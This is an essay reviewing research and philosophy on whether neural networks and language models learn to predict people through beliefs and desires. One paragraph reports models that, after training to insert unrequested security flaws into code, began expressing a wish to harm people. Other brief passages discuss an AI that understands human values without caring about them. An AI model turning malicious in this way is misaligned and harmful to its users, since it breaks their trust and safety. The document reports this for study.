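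A predictor might leave out some of the things people value. Wentworth says he values the happiness of people he will never meet, including some his choices will never affect. His choices can't reveal how much he values the happiness of those he can't affect, so a machine that had to predict only his choices would gain nothing by representing that value. A language model could gain by representing it, because it has to predict what people write, and Wentworth has written about it.

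### Networks without separate beliefs

In a related debate that predates language models, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* that if human memory works like certain neural networks, people don't have beliefs.

Ramsey and colleagues began with a set of ordinary assumptions about beliefs and desires, which they called propositional modularity. We assume that someone can gain or lose beliefs one at a time, as when Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten only that his car keys are in the refrigerator. We also assume that one belief or desire can cause an action while another plays no part. If Alice wants to send some e-mail and also wants to talk to her research assistant, there should be a fact about which desire made her go to the office.

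They then trained a small network, Network A, to judge sixteen statements, such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have fleas" (false). It had sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit. It learned all sixteen and also judged some new ones correctly, such as "Cats have legs". But no single part of the network stored the fact that dogs have fur. Almost every connection helped to store many facts, so it made no sense to ask which stored fact had produced an answer. The researchers trained a second network on the same statements plus "Fish have eggs". It differed from the first in many places, and none of the differences could be identified as the new fact.

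If human memory is like this, a strong predictor might do better by tracking something other than beliefs. However, Ramsey and colleagues didn't argue that human memory is like this, only that if it were, there would be reason to doubt that beliefs exist. Dennett's argument from patterns would still hold in that case, because a description of people in terms of beliefs can be short and mostly accurate even if nothing in the brain corresponds to each belief.

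The argument may matter more for how the predictor works internally. A network might store information about Anna the way Network A stores facts about dogs, with no separate variable for where she thinks the milk is. That network would not meet the second of the three conditions for adopting the stance, however good its predictions were.

Egan (1995) replied in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* that a representation can be spread across a network and still have effects of its own. Geneticists say that a gene causes sickle-cell anaemia, even though the gene's complicated chemical structure may have no special significance in biochemistry. Egan also cites a simple network, described by Forster and Saidel, in which a single representation can be added or deleted even though it is spread across the network. So a network may have a variable for Anna's belief even if no single unit stands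 for it.

Ramsey and colleagues conceded that their networks might store facts separately in some way nobody had noticed, and that discovering this would seriously undermine their argument. They thought it was up to their critics to find it. Researchers can now look for such hidden storage with probes and causal interventions.

They also considered whether a belief could be a pattern of activity in the hidden units. They rejected this because the pattern disappears as soon as the network processes another statement, whereas people go on believing for years that kangaroos are marsupials, even when they aren't thinking about it. This is a good objection if we are looking for the network's own lasting beliefs. But a network that predicts what Anna will do needs to represent her belief only while making the prediction, so a temporary pattern is enough.

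### Predicting people without being like them

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that learning to predict people wouldn't make an AI similar to them. In *Won’t LLMs be like the humans in the data they’re trained on?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine an actress who learns to predict each of the drunks in a bar. She doesn't get drunk herself. If she did, she would predict them less well, and might confuse one with another. Similarly, they think a language model can learn to predict what angry people write without becoming angry.

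Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people partly predict one another by becoming a little like them. To predict what Alice will do when she is angry, I can let myself feel some anger and see what I would do. This works because Alice and I have similar brains. A language model starts out unlike any of the people it has to predict, so they expect it to find other methods. They add that efficient reasoning about a complicated event usually doesn't involve simulating it in detail, partly because the reasoner has to keep track of many possible outcomes at once.

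This undermines one reason for thinking the intentional stance is the obvious way to model people. It may seem obvious to us because we can use our own minds as a guide, which a network can't do. But we can't infer from this what the network will do instead. The actress might predict each drunk by keeping track of what he wants and who he thinks has insulted him, and she could do that sober. If she were unsure what he wants, she could give each possibility a probability. Dennett's argument that attributing beliefs and desires saves calculation applies even if the predictor doesn't share them.

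Yudkowsky and Soares can accept that an AI could understand people in terms of beliefs and desires. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* summarises their position, and that of their colleague Rob Bensinger, as a worry about whether an AI would care about human values, not whether it would understand them. An AI could know in detail what people want and use that knowledge only to predict what they will do.

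## The case that language models learn the stance from human writing

The kitchen network had to infer people's beliefs from where they stood and what they reached for. A language model has more evidence, because it learns from text full of sentences such as "Anna thought the milk was still in the fridge". The people who wrote those sentences had already taken the intentional stance, so a model that learns to predict their writing could copy the stance from them without having to discover it from behaviour.

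Steiner doubts that a machine left to find its own efficient way of modelling people would arrive at ours. In *The artificial intentional stance*, he concludes that an AI should instead copy the human way of thinking, and that it will need "information from humans, about humans" to do so. Text supplies a huge amount of that information, but it includes the yellow-bile account of temper as well as the Freudian one. A good predictor of text has to continue each account in its own terms, so it may learn many psychologies and favour none of them.

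Stories may also show the pattern of beliefs and desires more clearly than life does. A novelist usually decides where a character will look for a letter by considering what the character knows and wants. Real people get distracted and look in the wrong drawer, which obscures the pattern like the noise in Dennett's dot pictures.

*Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) offers some evidence that models learn about characters in this way. It examines BERT, an early language model trained on Wikipedia and novels. BERT reached 66 per cent accuracy in a test where a version trained only on Wikipedia reached 54. The passages most informative about what BERT had learned from fiction all had several characters, whose interactions depended on somebody's intentions. This suggests where the model's knowledge came from, but not how the model stores it. A model that learns from novels may also learn writers'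 mistaken ideas about how people behave.

### Andreas's argument

The computer scientist Jacob Andreas thinks that text would push a model towards beliefs and desires even if no sentence mentioned them, because every sentence has an author who had some. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, describes writing in three steps:

1. A writer has certain beliefs and desires.
2. These lead the writer to form an intention to communicate something.
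3. The writer produces a text that carries out the intention.

A language model receives only the text. But if we let s stand for the writer's beliefs, desires and intention together, an ideal predictor's forecast must satisfy

P(next word | text so far) = Σₛ P(next word | text so far, s) × P(s | text so far)

where the sum runs over all the states the writer might be in. The last term is a guess about the writer, which changes with each new word. For example, Andreas imagines a text that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are". If the next word is "sentient", a predictor needs some idea of what else a person believes who believes that. It can't rely on having seen the sentence before, because very few people have written it.

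A network could calculate the left side of the equation without containing a guess about the writer, just as Dennett's Martians could predict the stockbroker without knowing that he was placing an order. Andreas expects networks to represent the writer's state anyway, because they have already learned to represent grammatical structure without anyone labelling it.

He claims that the models of 2022 sometimes form partial, approximate representations of what the writer, or someone mentioned in the text, believes, desires and intends, and that these representations affect what the models write next. He doesn't claim that the models have beliefs of their own. They learn from people who contradict one another, so he sees no reason to expect a model to hold a single view about anything.

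### The early experiments

Andreas first tested his claims on an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, A, and a third believed another set, B. The rest believed everything in both sets, including the contradictions. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles of ten statements each, unlabelled by author. A probe of the network's activations at the fifth position in an article then identified the type of author 98 per cent of the time.

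That is probably about as accurate as anyone could be. Suppose that A and B are the same size and don't overlap, and that the probe is given five statements. An author who believes everything will draw all five from the same set one time in sixteen, and will then be indistinguishable from an author who believes only that set. Since a third of the authors believe everything, the best possible guesser is right about 98 per cent of the time (1 − 1/3 × 1/16).

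Andreas could also control what the network wrote. When he set its starting state to the average state for articles by A authors, it wrote like an A author 89 per cent of the time.

This shows that a network can learn a variable for the source of a text without any labels, and can use it. But the network only had to learn which statements occur together. It could have done just as well if the articles had differed in subject and all the authors had agreed. These authors also didn't want anything, so the experiment provides no evidence about desires.

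The other experiments that Andreas reviews used language models from 2017 to 2022, which are now outdated. In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on the text of 82 million Amazon reviews. The activation of a single neuron predicted with 92 per cent accuracy whether a review was favourable, although the network had never seen the star ratings. Fixing the neuron at a high or low value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews. Andreas counts the neuron as representing the writer's intention to praise or criticise.

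In 2021, Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas studied two language models that processed text adventures and simple laboratory instructions. Probes could read the state of objects in the text, such as whether a beaker was full, with up to 97 per cent accuracy. They could do this even when the text only implied the object's state. After the researchers edited the models' activations to represent a full beaker as empty, the models never suggested pouring it out.

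Andreas describes these as representations of beliefs, because the text reports what somebody in the laboratory or the game has observed. But in these texts, that person's beliefs usually match the facts. A model could pass this test by tracking where the milk is rather than where Anna thinks it is.

His evidence about desires comes from questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. Stephanie Lin and colleagues found in 2022 that a model answered about 38 per cent of them truthfully. This rose to 58 per cent when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, and fell below 20 per cent when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. The model evidently adjusted its answers to the kind of person who seemed to be giving them. It may have inferred that Professor Smith wants to tell the truth, or just learned what sort of sentence tends to follow a professor's name.

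Andreas himself says that the experiments found only narrow slices of belief, desire and intention, each useful for a particular task.

### Steiner's shared space

Before Andreas's paper, Steiner had considered using language more deliberately, by training an AI to represent the world and sentences about it in the same internal space. One part of the AI would compress what its sensors recorded into a short summary and then reconstruct the recording from that summary. Another part would do the same for sentences, using the same kind of summary. The AI would also train on some scenes paired with descriptions, so that a scene and its description ended up with similar summaries.

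Words would then attach to features of the AI's model of the world. To show why this might help, Steiner describes an image classifier that recognises dogs by fur texture, and so fails on hairless dogs. If the AI also had to make sense of the word "dog", it would be under pressure to form a concept that included them. He hoped that words such as "wants" would likewise push it towards human concepts of people. Engineers could then give it a phrase such as "human values satisfied" and have it choose actions that made the world fit the description.

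Steiner thought the scheme would help with everyday cases, such as working out what to do about "Charlie wants to go to the gym", but he doubted that the AI would model people as they want to be modelled. Suppose Charlie often writes that he wants a cigarette, and sometimes that he wishes he didn't want one. The AI could connect both sentences to the right features of the world and still not know which one Charlie would like it to act on.

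In discussion with readers, he also raised a problem with the paired descriptions. Their immediate cause is someone typing on a keyboard, so the most accurate way to predict them is to model the typing. An AI might therefore connect the words to the keyboard instead of the gym. With only paired data, he thought, engineers would have to add a regularisation term and hope they had set it correctly. He expected the unpaired data to help, because training on it would reward the AI for finding patterns shared by language and the world.

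He also warned, more generally, that it is easy to hold a decent conversation without taking the intentional stance towards people. A fluent model may have learned how people talk about minds without using beliefs and desires to predict what anyone will do.

### Talking about minds and predicting by way of them

We would observe different things under these two outcomes. Suppose a model reads a story in which Anna puts the milk in the fridge and Ben moves it to the table, and the model then has to complete a sentence about Anna.

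| What Anna saw | Sentence to complete | A model that has learned only talk about minds | A model that predicts by way of minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| She was out | "Anna thinks the milk is in/on the…" | Fridge | Fridge |
| She was out | "Anna goes to get the milk from the…" | Table, or whichever place the wording favours | Fridge |
| She watched | "Anna thinks the milk is in/on the…" | Perhaps fridge | Table |

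The last row differs because writers often use "thinks" when describing someone who is wrong. A model could learn that habit and apply it to Anna even when she has seen everything. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) reports signs of this pattern in an open language model, though training after the prediction phase improved the model's forecasts of what characters would do. People respond to "thinks" in a similar way, but *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) reports that they are more sensitive than language models to what a character knows.

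We can also test whether the model takes desires into account. If we change the story so that Anna wants to put her laptop somewhere away from the milk, a model that predicts her actions from her beliefs and desires should now have her avoid the fridge. Another test is to look inside the model. If it uses a single representation of Anna's belief, changing that representation should alter both what the model writes about her thoughts and where it has her go. If it has only learned to write about minds, its description of her thoughts might change while her destination stays the same.

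### Recent arguments about authors and characters

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, make the best recent case that models learn how people talk without learning to model their minds. They argue that training on text gives us reason to expect sensible answers to prompts worded like the training data, but not to prompts that resemble it only in meaning. To test this, they changed a few words in each of 30 short descriptions of good or bad behaviour, which altered the meaning but kept the wording similar. They asked 374 people and four language models to rate how ethical the behaviour was, from −4 to +4.

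Some changes altered only what the person was trying to do. In one item, someone cuts off an elder's beard "to shame him". Changing one letter, to make it "to shave him", raised people's average rating from −2.94 to 0.48. The rating from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, hardly moved, from −3.90 to −3.82. In another item, someone finds an expensive briefcase and tries to find its owner. In the new version, they try to find its key. People's rating fell from 3.36 to −0.47, while the model's rose slightly. Across all 30 items, ratings moved on average by 2.20 points for people and by 0.42 to 1.25 points for the models.

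These are striking failures to notice what someone wants. But all four models are now old, and the two that moved most, both versions of Llama 3.1, moved about three times as far as GPT-4o-mini. We wouldn't expect such a difference if models that learn from text could only ever respond to wording. The argument about training shows that nothing guarantees a model will generalise by meaning, but some models may still do so.

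*Individualized Cognitive Simulation in Large Language Models* (2025) had models continue stories as a particular author would. They imitated the author's style but did poorly at reproducing deeper traits of the author's thinking, and larger models were better only at the style. This counts against the idea that a model infers a writer's whole state of mind, though Andreas claimed only that a model infers parts of it.

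Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that learning to predict text teaches a model to simulate the people and characters who appear in it. Their example is a story completed by a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained only to predict text. Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself, and David gives her a lukewarm reference. Marks and colleagues hold that writing this requires a model of what Linda and David believe and want, and of what the story's implied author intends. The example alone doesn't establish that, because the model's training data must have included many stories about rivals at work, and it could have imitated them.

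The evidence from further training is stronger. When researchers trained models to put security flaws into code that users had asked for, the models also began to express a wish to harm people. This didn't happen when users explicitly asked for flawed code. The code was the same in both cases, but it was a sign of a malicious programmer only when users hadn't asked for the flaws. In one such experiment, researchers found a feature inside the model that strongly controlled the change in behavior and also became active on quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text.

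This suggests that models connect actions to the sort of person who would do them. But malice is a character trait, and Andrews argued that predicting people from their traits differs from predicting them from their beliefs and desires. Marks and colleagues also explain some very unhuman mistakes, such as a model contradicting itself about whether 3 + 5 = 8, by saying that the model portrayed a character poorly. They may be right, but if every such mistake can be explained this way, it is hard to say what evidence would count against their view.

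Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) test beliefs more directly in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*. They drew on the psychiatrist Aaron Beck's theory that a belief about oneself, such as "I am incapable", shapes how a person reacts to events, explains them and copes with them. They trained ten language models on brief reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, all written as if by someone who held one of six such beliefs. Very few of the reactions named the belief. The models then chose among six replies in situations that tested other things, including how they coped and what they noticed. The share of replies that expressed the trained belief rose from 17 per cent to between 31 and 41 per cent.

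The training also changed what the models did. Those trained on the reactions of someone who felt incapable were three to six times as likely to answer "I don't know" to factual questions they could answer as those trained on the reactions of someone with the opposite belief. A model that had learned only the wording of the reactions would not be expected to do this. The trained models may have learned the connection from what people write about themselves or from what psychologists write about people. Wu and colleagues accept that their results can't distinguish Beck's theory from others that divide beliefs about the self in the same way.

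They also presented the same sentences as the thoughts of someone named Sam. The belief still spread, and the models' judgements about Sam changed slightly more than their judgements about themselves. But their judgements about Jordan, who never appeared in the training data, changed by almost as much. The models had mostly learned a general outlook rather than a belief specific to Sam. A model that treated the milk example the same way would predict that Ben looks in the fridge, too.

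## Does simplicity favour beliefs and desires, and does it settle which ones?

A language model could copy the intentional stance from human writing even if the stance were a clumsy way to predict people. Steiner's bolder hypothesis is that a predictor under pressure to stay simple, even one that never reads any text, will tend to describe people in terms of what they want and believe. Some of the mathematical work on this compares descriptions of behaviour based on goals with those based on reactions. Other work examines whether the simplest explanation of someone's behaviour also attributes the right goals to them.

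### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Dennett's choice between stances into a calculation. They consider any system that receives inputs and produces outputs, and leave the design stance aside. They describe the system as a device by giving a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs, or as an agent by giving a goal and assuming that the system usually does whatever best achieves it.

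They start from examples that Dennett used. Newton's laws directly explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, whereas supposing that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves the parabola unexplained. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "if the room is too cold, turn on the heating" and "keep the room close to the set temperature" are about equally simple. A program that plays Go is much simpler to describe by its goal. One part of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, can play at a high level by reacting to the board without searching ahead. A full description of its reactions would be mostly a long list of arbitrary-looking numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" takes a few words.

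There are many possible devices and many possible goals, so Orseau and colleagues average over each kind. Let M_d be the average probability that devices give to the observed behaviour, weighting each device by how plausible it was beforehand, and let M_g be the same average for agents. If device and agent seem equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

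This formula penalises complexity without a separate penalty term, because a family of explanations that could fit almost any outcome must spread its probability across them all, leaving little for the one that occurred.

To try it out, they simulated a maze in which a triangle can move up, down, left or right past walls and four coloured balloons. A device chooses each move based on what is in the square in front of it and the direction of its last move. These can combine in 24 ways, or contexts, so there are more than 100 trillion possible devices, even without counting those that sometimes act at random. There are only four possible goals, one for each balloon. An agent takes the best route to its balloon apart from occasional slips, and the formula averages over every possible rate of slipping.

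### Twelve moves through a maze

Suppose the triangle makes 12 moves, each of which is the single best of the four for reaching the red balloon. If every rate of slipping is equally likely beforehand, the first move has a 1/2 chance of being the best one. After one good move the chance rises to 2/3, then to 3/4, and so on up to 12/13. Multiplying these together gives 1/13. The red balloon is one of four equally weighted goals, so it contributes

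1/4 × 1/13 ≈ 0.019.

The other balloons can only add to this, so the agent side gets at least 0.019.

The probability that the device model gives to the triangle's moves depends on the route. In a new context, each of the four moves has probability 1/4. If the triangle makes the same move each time it returns to that context, the probability of that move rises to 2/5 on the second visit, 3/6 on the third, and so on. Over n visits, these probabilities multiply to 3!·n!/(n + 3)!.

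In a long straight corridor, all 12 moves share one context (nothing in front, last move upwards), so the device side gets 3!·12!/15!. In a staircase-shaped corridor with steps two squares long, the moves fall into four contexts of three moves each, so the device side gets (3!·3!/6!)⁴.

| Route | Agent side, at least | Device side | Probability of an agent, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight corridor | 0.019 | 0.0022 | 90% |
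| Staircase | 0.019 | 0.000006 | 99.97% |

The device model does much worse on the staircase because it has to learn the right move separately for each context, whereas a goal carries over from one context to the next. Westra claimed that beliefs and desires have the same advantage over habits, since they still give predictions in unfamiliar situations.

Orseau and colleagues found similar results for the routes they tried. When the triangle headed straight for the magenta balloon, the odds favoured the agent description by more than 900 to 1. They also favoured it when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, though 36 would have been enough, because that balloon was hard to reach by accident. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the device description by more than 200 million to 1. Another triangle turned whenever it met a wall, and the rule "if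 there is a wall in front, turn" described it better than a desire to avoid walls.

In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon, then changed course for another. The agent description did much better than the device description if it allowed for changes of goal, but worse if it didn't. A predictor of people would likewise need to allow for changes in their desires. Otherwise, it might do better with a list of their habits.

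A goal must also rule out some behaviour if it is to help with prediction. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, raise this problem for a different way of measuring goals, using the example of a mouse in a maze with no cheese. No route is better than any other, so a mouse that wanders at random counts as pursuing cheese as well as any mouse could. The formula in *Agents and Devices* avoids this problem because it divides the probability equally among the best moves. If all four moves are equally good, the goal predicts the mouse's moves no better than chance and so gains no advantage.

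### What the comparison leaves out

Orseau and colleagues worked out the best route to each balloon in advance, from a complete map, and didn't count this planning against the agent description. A network would need to contain the map and some way of finding routes through it. We can estimate when that would be worthwhile by converting the probabilities into bits, the unit in which we measured Dennett's dot pictures. On the staircase, the agent description takes about 5.7 bits and the device description about 17.3, so describing the behaviour by its goal saves roughly three bits per context. If the planning machinery took 3,000 bits to describe, the agent description would be shorter overall only after about a thousand contexts.

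The result also depends on which devices we include. A ball rolling along the straight corridor towards the balloon would count as an agent with 90 per cent probability, because the device model has no built-in tendency to keep going. If we added a rule to keep going, with the same allowance for slips, it would fit the corridor as well as the goal does. A rule to follow the corridor would fit the staircase too. To show that the triangle wants the red balloon, we would have to see it take the correct turning at several junctions, or reach the balloon from different starting points. Orseau and colleagues accept that their probability is subjective and reflects what the observer already knows.

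Their experiments also tested only goals. Their framework allows for an agent that is unsure about its surroundings and learns as it goes, but the agents in the maze always knew where the balloons were. None of them was mistaken about where something was, as Anna is when she goes to the fridge because she didn't see Ben move the milk.

Instead of choosing the devices ourselves, we could include every device that a computer program could implement, but this limits how much shorter an agent description can be than a device description. Solomonoff's prior includes all these programs. It is a simplicity prior, which gives hypotheses with shorter descriptions a higher starting probability, and it gives a program of length ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ. One of these programs is an interpreter that takes any goal, works out the best action and performs it, so any agent can be written as a device by adding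 its goal to the interpreter. If the interpreter is 1,000 bits long, the agent description can be at most about 1,000 bits shorter than the device description, however complicated the behaviour is and however long we watch it.

This weakens the contrast between agents and devices more than it weakens Steiner's hypothesis. The device that does so well is a program that contains a goal and plans how to reach it. It doesn't matter for the hypothesis whether we call that program a device or an agent.

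Orseau and colleagues consider using a speed prior, which also counts the time a program takes to run, to restore the contrast. The interpreter is then penalised for the time it spends planning. But planning on the agent side is still not penalised, so almost everything might now look like an agent. They suggest compensating by counting the length of each goal twice. This may be sensible, but someone then has to decide how heavily to penalise planning before the formula can be used to judge whether something is an agent.

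### Planners and rewards

The agents in the maze pursued their goals nearly as well as possible, apart from random slips, but people also make systematic mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what we can learn about someone's desires if we don't know in advance how rational they are.

They describe a person by a reward and a planner. The reward, R, is the value the person places on each action in each situation. The planner, p, turns a reward into behaviour, and it includes the person's false beliefs, biases and lapses as well as their good sense. The person's policy, π, is what they would do in every situation. A planner and a reward explain the policy if p(R) = π.

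The observer in this set-up already knows the person's whole policy, so it can predict everything the person will do and has nothing more to learn by watching. The theorems therefore concern what a machine could conclude about people's desires once it predicts them perfectly. They don't limit how well it could predict people.

Theorem 1 states that for any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy when given that reward. The proof takes one line, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces the policy. Suppose a woman always picks tea over coffee. She may love tea, or she may love coffee and be very bad at getting it, or she may care only about the price of copper and have a planner that makes her pick tea regardless.

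These alternatives seem absurd, and we might hope that a simplicity prior would get rid of them. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest program that produces them. Engineers can't compute this and use other penalties in practice, but it is the most general version of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer simpler explanations. They found that three useless explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be:

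- The woman wants nothing, and her planner produces her behaviour regardless. The reward is zero everywhere.
- She wants to do exactly what she does. The reward is 1 for whatever action she takes and 0 for any other, and she picks the action with the highest reward.
- She hates doing exactly what she does. The reward is −1 for whatever action she takes and 0 for any other, and she picks the action with the lowest reward.

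To see why these are so simple, let K stand for the length of the shortest program that produces something. We can always get the policy from a planner and reward by applying one to the other, which takes only a few extra symbols. If c is a small number that covers such extras, then for every planner and reward that explain the policy,

K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c.

So no explanation can be much shorter than the policy. But we can build each of the three useless explanations by adding a few symbols to the policy, so none is much longer than the policy.

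"She wants to do what she does" sounds reasonable as an explanation of her choice between tea and coffee, but it can't account for her mistakes. Suppose someone fills the tea tin with instant coffee one morning, and she spoons it into the pot. We would conclude that she wanted tea and was mistaken about the tin. But if she wants to do whatever she does, she wanted to put coffee in the pot. The other two explanations don't identify her mistake either. If she wants nothing, she can't make mistakes, and if she hates everything she does, putting coffee in the pot was no worse a mistake than making tea the day before.

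The woman who wants nothing is a device in the sense of *Agents and Devices*. The method in that paper could still pick out the right balloon because it fixed the planner in advance, by assuming that agents usually take the best route, and had to infer only the reward.

### Swapping likes and dislikes

There is a further problem even if we find the right explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner, −p, as the planner that treats every reward as if it had the opposite sign, so that −p(R) = p(−R). It follows that

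−p(−R) = p(R) = π.

If a planner and reward explain someone's behaviour, we can put a minus sign in front of both and explain it equally well. The new explanation is about as simple as the old one. According to it, the woman hates tea and is as skilled at getting what she dislikes as we thought she was at getting what she likes, and she makes the same mistake with the tin.

If an AI that was trying to help her chose the wrong one of these two explanations, it would set out to give her whatever she liked least. More generally, Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that an AI that can't rule out any reward has no safe option. Whatever it does, there is some reward under which it would do at least half as badly as the worst possible result.

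This problem matters much less for a machine that only has to predict her, because the two explanations are the same calculation with the signs changed. If a network contains a number that rises with her liking for tea, its forecasts are the same whether we label that number "liking" or "dislike" with the sign reversed. A probe would find the number in either case. The result shows that an AI could misread people's desires, but it gives no reason to think that a network would predict people without variables for desires.

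The explanation on which she wants nothing is more of a challenge, because a network built that way might have no variable for her desires. But Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already has the policy, whereas a network has to calculate what she will do. If the shortest way to do that is to keep track of what she wants and believes, then even the explanation on which she "wants nothing" would contain that information, as part of the planner.

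### Is the sensible explanation more complicated?

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that any explanation people would find reasonable is more complicated than the three useless ones, and they give several arguments for this.

Human irrationality takes a lot of detail to describe. In one experiment, the amount people would pay for various goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, which researchers had reminded them of beforehand. An accurate planner would have to include the size of this effect and the reason it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what is rational also differ between people and between cultures, and the same person may change their mind after hearing an argument. We would have to settle these disagreements to specify one sensible explanation, and behaviour alone doesn't settle them. Philosophers and economists have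 long looked, without success, for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour.

The evidence about social security numbers shows that a sensible explanation would be complicated, but the conjecture requires it to be more complicated than the behaviour itself. Anything that predicts what people will pay for chocolate has to include the effect of those numbers, whether or not it calls the effect a bias. The shortest program that produces someone's behaviour may still use a sensible planner and reward. The useless explanations would then be slightly longer, because they would have to contain the sensible one to produce the behaviour.

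The argument from disagreement is better. Deciding whether an action was a mistake or reflected an unusual preference adds information that a predictor doesn't need. But even if the conjecture is false, simplicity helps little, because it would favour the sensible explanation over the useless ones by only a few symbols and would hardly favour it over its negative.

Even if we knew that the woman was sensible, we would still have to choose which goal to attribute to her. She might want tea, or a drink that isn't bitter, or whatever her mother used to drink. Rajcic and Søgaard raise the same problem with a mouse that runs towards some cheese. It might want that piece of cheese, or any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. A simplicity prior can rule out goals with pointless extra clauses, such as "tea, except on 3 March 2090", but it can't easily choose between short goals that have always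 led to the same action. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, and that an attempt to measure it shows only how well a particular model fits. A predictor could cope with this by giving each goal a probability until the goals lead to different actions, as they might if the café ran out of tea.

### Other ways to choose an explanation

The length of a program depends on the language we write it in. We could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character and every other explanation is extremely long. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and limit their results to languages in which basic steps are short, such as applying a planner to a reward or adding a minus sign. That limit is hard to object to, since most ordinary programming languages meet it. But people may judge one another in something more like the invented language,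 where the sensible explanation is much shorter than the others.

Armstrong (2019) later developed this idea in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, a reply to a reader called Veedrac. Veedrac accepted that simplicity can't distinguish a planner and reward from their negatives, but thought it might still distinguish a physical person who is good at getting good results from one who is reliably bad at getting bad ones. Armstrong replied that someone's preferences aren't a fact about the world in this sense, but an interpretation that we choose for some purpose. Evolution has given us what he calls an empathy machine, which predicts other people by treating them as similar to ourselves. It makes one interpretation of a person feel obvious to us, but that interpretation would be complicated for a mind without the machine. He compares it to explaining a storm by saying that Thor is angry,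 which is easy for us to understand but much more complicated than electromagnetism.

"Skilled tea-lover" and "incompetent coffee-lover" could describe the same brain, and we can't then choose between them by asking which brain is simpler. Veedrac's point would help if the descriptions applied to different brains, because one brain might be simpler. Armstrong adds that an AI could predict people perfectly and still conclude, without being wrong, that they are fully rational. That AI would still attribute preferences to people, though not the ones they would recognise.

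We might learn more by looking at how a person thinks as well as what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a woman who holds a very strong hand at poker. Only one unlikely pair of cards would beat her, and she calls even though her opponent is betting as if he has it. She may want his money and be relying on the odds. Or she may be attracted to him, want to flatter him by letting him win, and believe from his confidence that he will. Either explanation would lead her to call, but her desires would be opposite and her beliefs different. If we could read her thoughts as a program, we could see whether she was estimating her chances from the cards or from his behaviour. But we would still have to be sure that we had interpreted the parts of the program correctly.

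In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) offer a formal test of this kind. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent can't observe everything that matters.) They try to match each internal state of a system to a set of beliefs. Whenever the system receives new information, its next state must match the beliefs that Bayes' theorem would produce, and its actions must be the best ones given those beliefs. This rules out many interpretations that would fit the behaviour alone. However, the test requires perfect updating, which people don't manage, and a machine that learns from what people do or write has no access to their internal states.

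Limits on computation do little to exclude the useless explanations, although some of them look slow. Armstrong and Mindermann show that if the woman wants to do whatever she does, her planner can recognise this sort of reward and check only once which action she would take, rather than testing every action. The explanation on which she wants nothing is already fast. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complicated. This excludes all three useless explanations but allows mixtures of them, such as one for the mornings and another for the afternoons. Limits on computation may still affect how a network works out what she will do, which is where Dennett expected the intentional stance to save effort.

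People usually agree about what others want, even though the theorems apply to them too. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions beyond simplicity, about which desires are likely and what counts as more or less rational. People can't have learned these assumptions just by observing behaviour. Language models might pick them up from text, because people constantly write down what they think others want. Writing is a kind of behaviour, so the theorems apply to it too, and even a million sentences about her love of tea wouldn't prove that she loves it. But learning the assumptions behind those sentences would help a model predict them.

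### Many agents in one behaviour

When a system is described by a planner and a reward, its beliefs are only an implicit part of the planner. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, make beliefs more explicit. They start with a complete description of how a system would respond to any series of inputs. To interpret the system as an agent, they imagine an environment for it and specify what counts as success there. The imagined environment represents the system's beliefs about its surroundings, which may be quite wrong, and success represents what it wants. The interpretation fits if no other behaviour would give the system a better chance of succeeding at least once in that environment.

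Every system has at least one interpretation in terms of beliefs and desires that fits it, though some of these interpretations are trivial. For example, we could suppose that a stone wants something it has no chance of getting, in which case no plan would work better than lying still.

We might therefore also require that no other behaviour would do as well. McGregor and colleagues show that a behaviour meets this requirement under some interpretation if and only if it is deterministic, meaning it involves no chance. A system that sometimes acts at random could do equally well by always following one of the courses of action it mixes. If a system never acts at random, we can imagine an environment in which any departure from its actual behaviour would permanently destroy its chance of success. For example, we could suppose that the woman drinks tea because she believes a single cup of coffee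 would ruin her life.

The same behaviour can usually be interpreted in many other ways, which may be very different from one another. In standard theories of rational choice, someone's preferences determine how much they value each outcome, apart from simple changes such as the choice of scale. McGregor and colleagues find no such simple relationship between the possible interpretations when they infer beliefs and goals together from behaviour.

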